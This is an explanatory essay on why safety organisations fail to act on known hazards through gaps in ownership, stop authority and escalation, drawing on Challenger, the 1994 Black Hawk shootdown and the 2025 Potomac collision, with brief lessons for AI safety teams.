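# Ownership, authority and escalation: how safety organisations fail, and what AI safety teams can learn from it

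## What a safety organisation does and three ways it can fail

A safety organisation is the people and groups inside a company or agency whose job is to find, assess and limit hazards. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident but has not yet done so, such as a cracked seal, an exhausted crew or an alarm that someone has switched off. Airlines, nuclear utilities, space agencies and the larger AI developers all have safety organisations. A safety organisation may be a single department or a mix of inspectors, review boards and engineers who report to different managers.

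*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and several other disasters. It concludes that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisations from acting. The paper draws on other people's investigations and does not count cases, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. Where the pattern holds, better detection would not have helped much, because somebody had already seen the danger. An organisation can fail to act on a known hazard in three ways: nobody has the job of dealing with it, the people who see it cannot stop the work, or the warning never reaches anyone who can.

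### Line management and the safety function

Line management means the managers responsible for producing the output, such as flights, electricity, launches or AI models. They control the schedule, the staff and most of the money. They also do much of the work that keeps a plant safe from day to day, such as ordering maintenance and training operators. So why employ separate people to look for hazards?

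This is because a delay causes a line manager certain trouble this month, while the accident it might prevent was unlikely anyway, and if the accident doesn't happen, nobody will know that the delay prevented it. A manager who weighs the two alone will tend to cut the safety margin, even when acting in good faith. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a field study of US Navy aircraft carriers at sea, describes one such trade-off. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's workup, the training period before a deployment, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult ocean exercise. They got through, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The referees of the exercise adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate, so the cut affected the evaluation as well as the training.

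A separate safety function lets someone who isn't responsible for the schedule judge whether the work is safe. This helps only if the function is independent, meaning that safety staff do not depend for pay, promotion, budget or information on the people whose work they judge. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department that, as Kroll and colleagues recount, ran a stress test showing how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. It responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and it collapsed. Separation also has drawbacks. Safety staff are further from the work and know less about it, and line managers can come to think of hazards as the safety department's responsibility.

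### Ownership, authority and escalation

Ownership means that one named person or post is responsible for making sure a given hazard is dealt with, and is accountable if it isn't. Suppose four flatmates hear the smoke detector chirp for a new battery, and for three weeks each assumes that another is dealing with it. All four know about the hazard, but none of them owns it. An owner wouldn't have to change the battery personally, but could ask the landlord to do it and check that he has.

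Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others must follow. Stop authority is the right to halt an operation, a test or a release without first persuading line management. A lifeguard uses it to clear a pool, even if the swimmers complain and the pool loses money. On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the right and the duty to suspend flight operations at once when circumstances called for it. Superiors might review and even criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him in public if he was right. A document that records who may take which decision, such as who may pause a piece of work and who may restart it, sets out an organisation's decision rights.

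Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority when the person who has it cannot settle it. For example, a pharmacy assistant notices that two medicines on one prescription may clash and tells the pharmacist, who phones the doctor. The doctor's answer should then be recorded and passed back down to the assistant, which is called closure. Without closure, the assistant cannot tell whether anyone considered the concern or lost it, and may say nothing the next time.

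### The chain that every warning must pass

Put together, these terms describe a route with five links:

1. Someone notices a sign of trouble and recognises it as one.
2. Someone owns it.
3. Someone assesses it: how likely, how bad, how soon.
4. Someone with authority decides what to do, which may mean accepting the risk.
5. People carry out the decision, in full and in time.

A warning can reach someone who lacks the authority to act on it, as happened during a fire in New Mexico in May 2000. A crew had set out to burn 300 acres of Bandelier National Monument to clear away fuel for larger fires. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) reconstructs the night. Around midnight the man in charge, Mike Powell, sent an exhausted crew down the mountain, which left six people to hold a surprisingly active fire. At three in the morning he telephoned the regional dispatch centre and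 asked for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. He had noticed the problem, was responsible for it, and had worked out what he needed. The dispatcher replied that he could not approve the request and would have to wait for his supervisor, who came in at seven.

When the dispatch office did take up the request, its staff and the park's staff argued over who would pay and whether the rules allowed them to release crews before the fire had officially escaped. Even after the request was approved, a crew promised for nine arrived at eleven, and a helicopter came without its water bucket. The fire escaped at one in the afternoon. Two days later, high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it burned 235 homes. Nobody can show that approving the request at three o'clock would have saved them. The wind mattered a great deal, and investigators disputed whether Powell had pressed his request urgently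 enough. But Powell was the right person to give the warning, and he had to wait four hours for someone with the authority to act on it.

Some arithmetic makes the general difficulty plain. Suppose that each of the five links holds nine times out of ten, and that each holds or fails regardless of the others. The chance that a warning gets all the way through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

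or 59%. Now improve one link, say noticing, from 90% to 99%. The result is 0.99 × 0.9⁴ = 0.65. A tenfold cut in failures at one link buys six percentage points, and even a perfect link would bring the total only to 66%. To get nine warnings in ten through, all five links must hold about 98% of the time. The sum comes out differently when one link is far worse than the rest. If decisions go right only half the time and everything else 90%, the total is 33%, and bringing that one link up to the level of the others nearly doubles it. These percentages are illustrations; nobody has measured them. They do suggest that an organisation should find out which link is weakest before it spends money on the one it already does well.

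Real links are not independent, though. One budget cut can reduce the number of inspectors, analysts and repair crews, and one deadline can hurry all of them. At Chernobyl, according to Kroll and colleagues, the operators postponed a planned safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories that had production quotas. The delay both created a hazardous condition in the reactor and pushed the test into the night, when the late shift did not recognise the hazard.

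Suppose each link holds 98% of the time in quiet periods and 82% of the time in a rush, and the two are equally common, so the average is still 90%. A warning then gets through 90% of the time in quiet periods and 37% of the time in a rush. The overall figure is 64%, slightly better than before. But more of the failures now happen in a rush, when new hazards are also most likely to appear. If four out of five serious warnings arise in a rush, the overall figure for those warnings drops to 48%.

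Backups fare worse, because they help only if they don't fail together. If two independent reviewers each miss one warning in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they share a deadline, with the quiet and rushed periods just described, both will miss about three in a hundred while the rush lasts. Nuclear reactors face the same problem. *Fukushima* (2011), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that severe reactor accidents have happened much more often than the risk models predicted, and that the models cope poorly with a single event, such as a tsunami, that disables several safety systems.

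Links in the chain can also weaken slowly, without deadline pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger, the shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. She called the process normalisation of deviance, which means coming to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. Suppose a part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers look into it, and the shuttle flies again and returns safely. People then take the safe return as evidence that the deviation is tolerable, and they compare the next, slightly worse one with the last flight instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. People still notice and report deviations, but assessment has stopped working because it always concludes that they are normal.

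Inferring safety from a clean record is dangerous largely because the reasoning seems sound to the people doing it. If a flaw destroys one flight in fifty, there is still about a two in three chance that twenty flights in a row will be safe, so twenty safe flights are very weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

### Two schools on hazardous organisations

In the 1980s, two groups of researchers disagreed about how far better organisation can improve safety, and most later work on safety organisations starts from one view or the other.

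In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a simple production line, a fault affects the next step and people can see it happen, while in a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event sets off the next before anybody can step in. Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Adding alarms or safeguards may even backfire, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow wrote that some systems are too dangerous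 to exist, whatever effort people put into them.

Perrow thought that some disasters could be prevented. In *Normal Accidents*, an essay in The Montreal Review, he reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but an unexpected interaction of failures causes an accident anyway. By that standard, he wrote, Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, and both were preventable. Accidents in which people knew of the hazard and let it stand mostly fall outside his theory too. The theory does set a limit, because in a true normal accident nobody could have recognised a warning beforehand, so the chain never starts.

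The other school began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with organisations that seemed bound to fail but had not: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called an organisation high-reliability if it had far fewer accidents than its hazardous work would suggest.

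Crews on the aircraft carriers were young, and nearly everyone aboard was replaced every forty months or so. For each landing, sailors had to set four separate arresting-gear engines by hand to match the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft, and a wrong setting could lose the plane. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. Rochlin and colleagues credit constant retraining and overlapping checks, with as many as a dozen people listening in on the settings at any moment.

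Weick and Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Deference to expertise bears most directly on authority. In routine work the hierarchy decides, but when events move fast, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The dispatcher in New Mexico did the reverse when he made the man watching the fire wait for a supervisor who wasn't watching it. But deference can go too far. Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, took over from Powell that morning, and Weick and Sutcliffe raise what they call a remote possibility, that others watched the fire less closely because he was there.

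The two schools disagree most sharply about redundancy. The Berkeley group holds that extra listeners catch errors, while Perrow argues that an extra layer also adds complexity. The record of aircraft carriers favours the Berkeley view where the task is well understood and people rehearse it daily. However, the Berkeley researchers picked organisations already known for success and, as Roberts concedes, never agreed on a definition of what they were studying.

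### What AI safety teams are

At an AI company, line management consists of the people who train models and turn them into products, and the safety organisation usually does four kinds of work. Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what its developers intend, and how to tell when it does not. Evaluation teams measure a model's capabilities and the harm it could do or help with, partly by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Safeguards teams build protections around a model in use, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and watch for misuse. Security and incident-response staff guard the model and the company's systems against theft and intrusion, and take charge when something goes wrong. Many of the larger developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Kroll and colleagues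 are sceptical of much of the field and reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They object that techniques such as alignment, red teaming and filters treat safety as a property of the model and leave the organisation around it unexamined. They list a safety review with no power of veto as one typical weakness, but do not tie it to any named company.

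## How a known hazard ends up without an owner

A hazard can go without an owner even when dozens of people know about it. It may lie on the boundary between two units that each think it is the other's problem. It may come from a combination of parts that each have an owner, while nobody owns the combination. Or so many people may share responsibility for it that each expects someone else to act. All three occurred in two air disasters, about thirty years apart, that involved US Army Black Hawk helicopters.

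### A boundary between two units

From 1991 a coalition that included the United States kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. US Air Force fighters patrolled the zone, while US Army helicopters carried officers and supplies into it. An AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar plane supported both. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative office of the US Congress, reports that the plane's tasks included providing warning and control inside the zone and identifying every unknown aircraft.

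On 14 April 1994 two F-15 fighters flew in to check that the zone was clear of hostile aircraft. Two Black Hawk helicopters with 26 people aboard were already there. The AWACS crew knew this, but the fighter pilots didn't. The pilots picked up the helicopters on radar and couldn't identify them electronically. They twice reported the contact to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks. Each pilot then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to be likely to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, and the fighters shot both down, killing everyone aboard.

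The AWACS had orders to control and monitor helicopters in the zone, but its crew believed that Army Black Hawks were not their responsibility. When investigators asked who was supposed to track them, one officer said he didn't know and another answered "No one is responsible" (*1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). The Air Force's accident board traced the cause to the task force's command, which had given its component organisations no clear guidance and had never integrated the Army's helicopter flights with Air Force operations. *Friendly Fire* (Snook, 2000) calls the underlying process practical drift. Each unit gradually replaces the written procedures with habits that suit its own work, and this causes no trouble until two units have to rely on each other.

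One officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, did have authority under the airspace rules to call fighters off an unknown aircraft. He represented the director of air operations. The commander of the air component told the accident board that this officer had no such authority, but GAO found the testimony wrong, and the director, who called the officer "his eyes and ears", contradicted it. The rules also required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the officer. On 14 April the pilots did not call him, although the director had repeated the requirement about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. The board believed the officer knew of the 14 April intercept anyway.

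It was also hard to hold anyone to account afterwards. The military investigated fourteen officers. A court-martial acquitted one of them, the AWACS senior director. Ten others received letters ranging from counselling to reprimand, and three faced no action. One of the hundreds of corrections that followed dealt directly with the boundary by adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily order that listed the coalition's flights.

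A hazard can also lack an owner at the boundary between two organisations, such as an airline and its maintenance contractor, or an AI company and the outside evaluators who test its models. This is harder to fix than a gap inside one organisation, because the two have no common superior who can decide which of them is responsible for the hazard.

### A hazard that many people share

The fighter pilots had their own safeguard, which was that the second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. According to *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), that pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly. A lone pilot who knew that nobody would check his judgement might have made a second pass.

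The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this sort of waiting as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N people gains b if at least one of them acts, and each person who acts loses c, which is less than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. For example, ten engineers on a mailing list might all see the same odd reading from a pump. Each would rather spend the afternoon looking into it than let the pump fail, but would prefer that one of the other nine did it.

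Suppose that all of them reason alike. They can't all be certain to act, because then any one of them could save the cost by staying put. They can't all be certain to do nothing either, because then any one of them would gain by acting. The only stable pattern in which everyone behaves the same way is one where each acts with some probability, set so that acting and not acting pay equally well. Call the chance that a given person does nothing q. Then:

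- acting pays b − c, whatever the others do;
- doing nothing pays b × (1 − q^(N−1)), since it pays only if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts.

Setting the two equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people do nothing is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
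|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

So a group of ten people who all know about the hazard, and all want someone to deal with it, is four times as likely to leave it alone as a group of two. In still larger groups the chance rises towards 20% (c/b) but never exceeds it. The extra people don't make anyone better off on average either. Acting and waiting have the same expected payoff, so each person can expect b − c, which is what they would have got by doing the job themselves.

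These figures depend on strong assumptions. Everyone has noticed the hazard, would find it equally burdensome to act, would benefit equally from the fix, and cares only about themselves. One person's action is enough, and everyone chooses once, at the same moment, without knowing what the others have chosen. Real colleagues can ask each other, and some of them enjoy the repair work. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) later studied a version in which the players are not all alike. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that inaction still becomes more likely as the group grows under one realistic change, where several people may offer but only one of them has to do the work, much as with a shared inbox.

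A different change can make a larger group more likely to act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), this can happen when the burden of acting is low enough to begin with and falls steeply as more people join in. Signing a joint letter of concern is perhaps like that, since signing tenth is easier than signing first, but investigating a pump isn't.

The game also has stable patterns in which one particular person acts and the rest leave it to him. These patterns produce no failures as long as everyone knows beforehand who will act, and naming an owner gives them that knowledge.

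Organisations often add people as if people failed independently of one another, like backup pumps. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. A larger force is more likely to include someone secretly working with the attackers, and one such person can disable everyone's defence. Guards may become less careful because they rely on one another. And managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

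How much this slackening matters depends on numbers that nobody has. In Sagan's illustration, as described in Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards are otherwise independent, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn then assumed that each new guard cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 points. Under that assumption, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% and then declines slowly as guards are added. With a cut of 5%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of plausible size.

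Bunn also gave reasons why a guard might do better in a larger force. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. But he also cited interviews suggesting that plants which hired in a hurry after the September 2001 attacks had ended up with tired guards and looser background checks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. The shared point of failure could make a larger force less secure. Slackening wasted effort and made that problem worse, while overconfidence did not cause any backfiring. These results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation. It is fair to conclude that extra watchers can lower security, but nobody has shown that they usually do.

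### Parts with owners and a combination without one

Safety engineers have long known that an accident can happen when no part has failed. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to the way parts interact, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, where a subsystem with a good record in a military tanker behaved differently in an airliner. Each part has a specification and someone responsible for it, but the hazard comes from two or three parts together and appears in none of the specifications.

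On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how several ordinary arrangements combined to create the hazard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had drawn down the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 descend across the same bank. According to the report, a helicopter at 200 feet above the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed out over the water.

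Army standards let pilots drift 100 feet above or below their intended altitude, and helicopter altimeters are also allowed some error. These tolerances are harmless in most places, but here pilot drift, alone or combined with altimeter error, could use up the whole vertical gap. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

FAA rules for drawing helicopter routes dealt with landmarks, restricted airspace and the wake of large airplanes, but did not require a route to stay clear of a landing path. FAA staff testified that the routes were never meant to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed thought that flying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of airplanes. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes. In practice, separation depended on helicopter pilots seeing and avoiding airplanes.

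Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. They came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times, always while the airliner was arriving. These counts come from radar and do not show whether the pilots could see each other, so not all of them were close calls in the ordinary sense. But in a separate analysis of Route 4's northern stretch, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the permitted altitude at some point.

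Several organisations held pieces of this evidence:

| Organisation | What it had | Why it did not see the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic staff | Radar tracks, automated risk scores, controllers' reports | Nobody routinely added up the close encounters |
| PSA Airlines | Pilots' reports and flight recorder data | Pilots had to report only the more urgent cockpit alerts, which do not sound below 900 feet |
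| US Army | A voluntary near-miss system | It contained no reports from the Washington area, and the Army did not pool flight data for safety |
| ASIAS, an FAA-backed programme that pools airlines' data | Data from 45 airlines | About half the airliners using the airport did not record the milder alerts |
| Pilots' and controllers' unions | Seats on the panels that review voluntary reports | They collected no safety data of their own |

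The 900-foot limit made the alert data especially misleading. Urgent collision alerts were less frequent near the airport than the national average, and by that measure it ranked 114th of 257 airports. The comparison would have reassured anyone who looked at it, but the equipment gave no such alerts where helicopters crossed the landing path.

### Requests that nobody answered

Scattered data explains why PSA or the Army missed the danger, but not why the FAA didn't act, since its own controllers had seen the danger and proposed a remedy. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided, a working group of controllers at the airport formally proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from runway 33. One member, who said the proposal went to the tower's air traffic manager, knew of no action or formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the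 route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or of a reply.

In 2022 the group made a smaller request. It asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, the places where a collision was most likely. The two aircraft later collided at one of them. In the same package, the group asked for changes to helicopter zone boundaries to reduce noise. The FAA's chart office made the noise changes but left out the hotspots. Its manager explained that hotspots belong to "ground or surface movement" and were not in the specification for this kind of chart. The office was responsible for the chart and applied its rules correctly, but nobody there seems to have had the job of deciding what else to do with a warning that didn't belong on it.

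Under FAA rules, the hazard did have an owner. The agency's regional directors for airport air traffic were responsible for reviewing every helicopter route chart each year, and only they could approve a change. The FAA could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart. Without records, we can't tell whether somebody considered the risk and accepted it, or whether nobody looked. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the placement of the route, the missing reviews, the failure to act on recommendations and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter error.

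Six weeks after the collision, the FAA took the disputed stretch of Route 4 off the charts. The change required nothing new, and controllers had been asking for something like it for more than eleven years. But it is much easier to close a route after 67 deaths than before, and officials in 2013 may have had security reasons that they couldn't discuss.

### Giving the hazard an owner

Nuclear regulators try to prevent arguments about boundaries by deciding in advance which organisation is responsible for a hazard. The first of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) places prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties too, and a regulator inspects the work, but the operator cannot delegate its responsibility to any of them. If a contractor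 makes a bad weld, the operator is still responsible for accepting it. Under a similar rule, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which ran the airspace over the Potomac, would have been responsible for the hazard there, whatever Army pilots believed about the route.

That settles which organisation is responsible, but not which person. Two American lists of the traits of a good nuclear safety culture, one from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, and one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), therefore include single-point accountability for nuclear safety decisions. Any number of people may advise, but one identifiable person answers for each decision. A committee can't do this well because, as Diekmann's game suggests, each member can expect another to chase the missing reply.

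Annex 19, the safety management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires each airline, airport or other service provider to name an accountable executive, a single, identifiable person who answers for how well its safety management system works. Under Part 5 of the FAA's regulations, which applies to airlines and some other aviation companies, this executive must have final authority over operations and control over the money and staff those operations need. Without these powers, the executive could be left waiting for someone else's approval, as Powell was during the New Mexico fire. Part 5 also requires companies to specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, since one executive can't personally follow thousands of hazards.

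PSA Airlines had to have an accountable executive, but its safety system still found no raised risk of collision with helicopters in Washington. That executive could own only hazards within the airline. Someone also had to own the point where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33, with access to everyone's data and the power to change the chart. Several of the NTSB's recommendations amount to creating that job. The NTSB asks the FAA to require that new helicopter routes provide separation from landing and departure paths, to check existing routes against that requirement, and to make sure that the annual reviews happen. Such a requirement makes someone responsible for how a helicopter route and a flight path fit together.

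The missing reviews suggest that naming an owner in a manual does little unless the owner has to produce something by a certain date, such as a signed review, and somebody else notices when it doesn't arrive. Otherwise the organisation believes the hazard has an owner and stops worrying, which may be worse than knowing it has none.

### Does a single owner make everyone else stop looking?

Critics of single ownership can use the volunteer's dilemma to argue against it. Once everybody knows who will act, nobody else has a reason to, so the owner has no backup. If the owner misses 5% of hazards, so does the organisation. That is better than the 17% missed when ten people wait on one another, but an owner who is overworked, away or badly informed could easily miss more than 17%.

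Something like this happened in the last minutes over the Potomac. The controller pointed out the airliner, and the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which would make his crew responsible for keeping clear. The controller agreed. But the instructor had probably not picked out the right aircraft. The NTSB found it likely that he had got into the habit of reporting traffic in sight before he had found it. It also warned that controllers could overestimate how much crews in this position knew and give them less help than they needed. Handing the job to one party can therefore make the other less watchful, particularly when the new owner can't see the hazard and nobody checks whether he can.

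The controller still kept some watch. About twenty seconds before the collision, he asked the crew again whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it, but a crew member happened to press a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The controller was also doing two jobs that evening, handling both helicopters and airplanes. His backup was therefore weak for reasons that had little to do with ownership.

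Other evidence suggests that a hazard can have a single owner while everyone keeps watching for it. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, each job had an owner, and every sailor on the flight deck also had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw danger. The nuclear lists also combine single-point accountability with a requirement that everyone take personal responsibility for safety and keep a questioning attitude. Plants may not do both in practice, however, and no investigator can compare the same airport with and without a hazard owner.

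Diekmann's formula does suggest how to keep both. The owner has to assess the hazard, find the money, and argue with whoever loses by the change. Everyone else only needs to report what they see, and an organisation can make that very easy. If the burden of reporting is 1% of what a person gains from it instead of 20%, the chance that all ten people stay silent falls from 17% to about 0.6%. Conversely, an owner who treats reports as complaints makes the next one harder to make, and gradually becomes the only person watching for hazards.

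## Safety staff who can advise but cannot stop the work

The owner of a hazard may understand it well and still be unable to do anything about it. Suppose the hygiene officer at a soup factory suspects contamination in a batch due to leave tonight. She can recommend holding it, but what happens next depends mostly on how the factory has set up her job. If the production manager sets her pay, she has a reason to keep quiet. If the laboratory sends its results to him first, she may not hear about them until the lorry has gone. If he decides on shipments at a meeting she doesn't attend, nobody there has to answer her. If she must prove that the soup will make people ill, she will usually fail, since most suspect batches turn out to be harmless. If she can appeal only to the production manager, she has no way to challenge his refusal.

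A safety function therefore needs its own budget and career path, access to information, a seat where managers make decisions, a burden of proof that rests on those who want to proceed, and a way to escalate past line management. Kroll and colleagues warn that without these, a critic may give only the appearance of scrutiny. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality. In their view, the organisation must agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue each time that it should be.

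Appendix B to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules lists eighteen criteria for quality assurance, the checking that equipment and work meet their requirements. Criterion I, on organisation, requires a plant to set down in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety. Quality assurance staff must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, to start or recommend solutions, and to verify that somebody has carried them out. They must report to a level of management high enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Whoever is responsible for any part of the quality assurance programme must also have direct access to the managers needed to make it work. Federal rules for companies that store spent nuclear fuel use nearly the same wording.

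Criterion I does not prescribe a particular organisation chart, because plants differ. It also does not explicitly give anyone the right to halt work, although NRC (2009) slides on quality assurance quote it under the heading "Stop Work Authority". Plants have to grant that right in their own procedures. The criterion also does not specify who must prove what when an engineer and a manager disagree, which was the problem on the night before Challenger's last launch.

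### The Challenger teleconference

Challenger's two booster rockets were made of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against hot gas. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Approval to fly went up through four levels: the contractors, project managers at Marshall and elsewhere, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, and NASA headquarters.

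On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) when Challenger was due to launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, wanted Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, to take charge of the question. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later that year that he had wanted engineering, not programme management, to make the decision.

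In a teleconference that evening, Lund initially recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer off the line and took about thirty. Around ten engineers were in the room with four managers. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until, by Boisjoly's account, they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

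Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the burden of proof had reversed without his noticing, and "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it. The most soot had passed the seals on the coldest previous launch, but seals had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the leakage would be at 26°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the proof was impossible anyway, because five of the joints held the next morning and an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

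Who carries the burden of proof makes a large difference. Suppose that losing a shuttle is a thousand times as bad as waiting for warmer weather. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever the cold adds more than one chance in a thousand of a loss. If the launch goes ahead unless engineers can show that the seals will probably fail, the threshold rises to one chance in two, and NASA flies with every risk in between. A fair listener might conclude from a few sooty seals that the risk was above one in a thousand, but hardly that it was above one in two. A rule that launches must be shown to be safe can't demand certainty either, because then nothing would fly. Lund's limit of 53°F was a workable compromise. It allowed flights in conditions that the boosters had already survived, and required evidence from anyone who wanted to fly outside them.

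The engineers could not take their concerns past the managers who disagreed with them. That afternoon, Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, had recommended that his superiors alert the programme manager in Houston, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. Boisjoly didn't claim a right to stop the launch himself, and testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide.

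### The missing safety staff

After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

Many of NASA's safety offices reported to the people they were meant to check. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Hardy, the man who was appalled, was that director's deputy. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of twenty. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another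 spent 10%. Marshall's safety workforce had also shrunk as the number of flights grew, apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle operational and expected routine flights to need less checking.

NASA had a formal way to stop a launch, called a launch constraint, but the authority to use it belonged to line management. After a seal in one of the boosters' nozzle joints eroded badly in 1985, Mulloy, the Marshall manager responsible for delivering the boosters, placed a constraint on the flights that followed. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither the programme manager nor headquarters knew that the constraint existed.

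A safety representative from Marshall or Houston might have had little to add to the telephone call that night. The commission thought that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident, but Marshall's safety office had missed the hazard for two years. Only one O-ring problem had appeared in the main booster joints during the first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth flight on had one. Wiley Bunn, who ran the office, said that the data "just jumps off the page" if you assemble it properly, which nobody had done. His office's reports also listed the joint as having a reliable backup seal, and still did five weeks after the accident. In 1983 the safety director in Houston had himself submitted the change that ended the reporting of Marshall's flight-safety problems to the programme manager. Staff with the time and independence to study the seals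 during 1984 and 1985 would probably have done more good than a safety representative on the call.

### Davis-Besse: a power that nobody used

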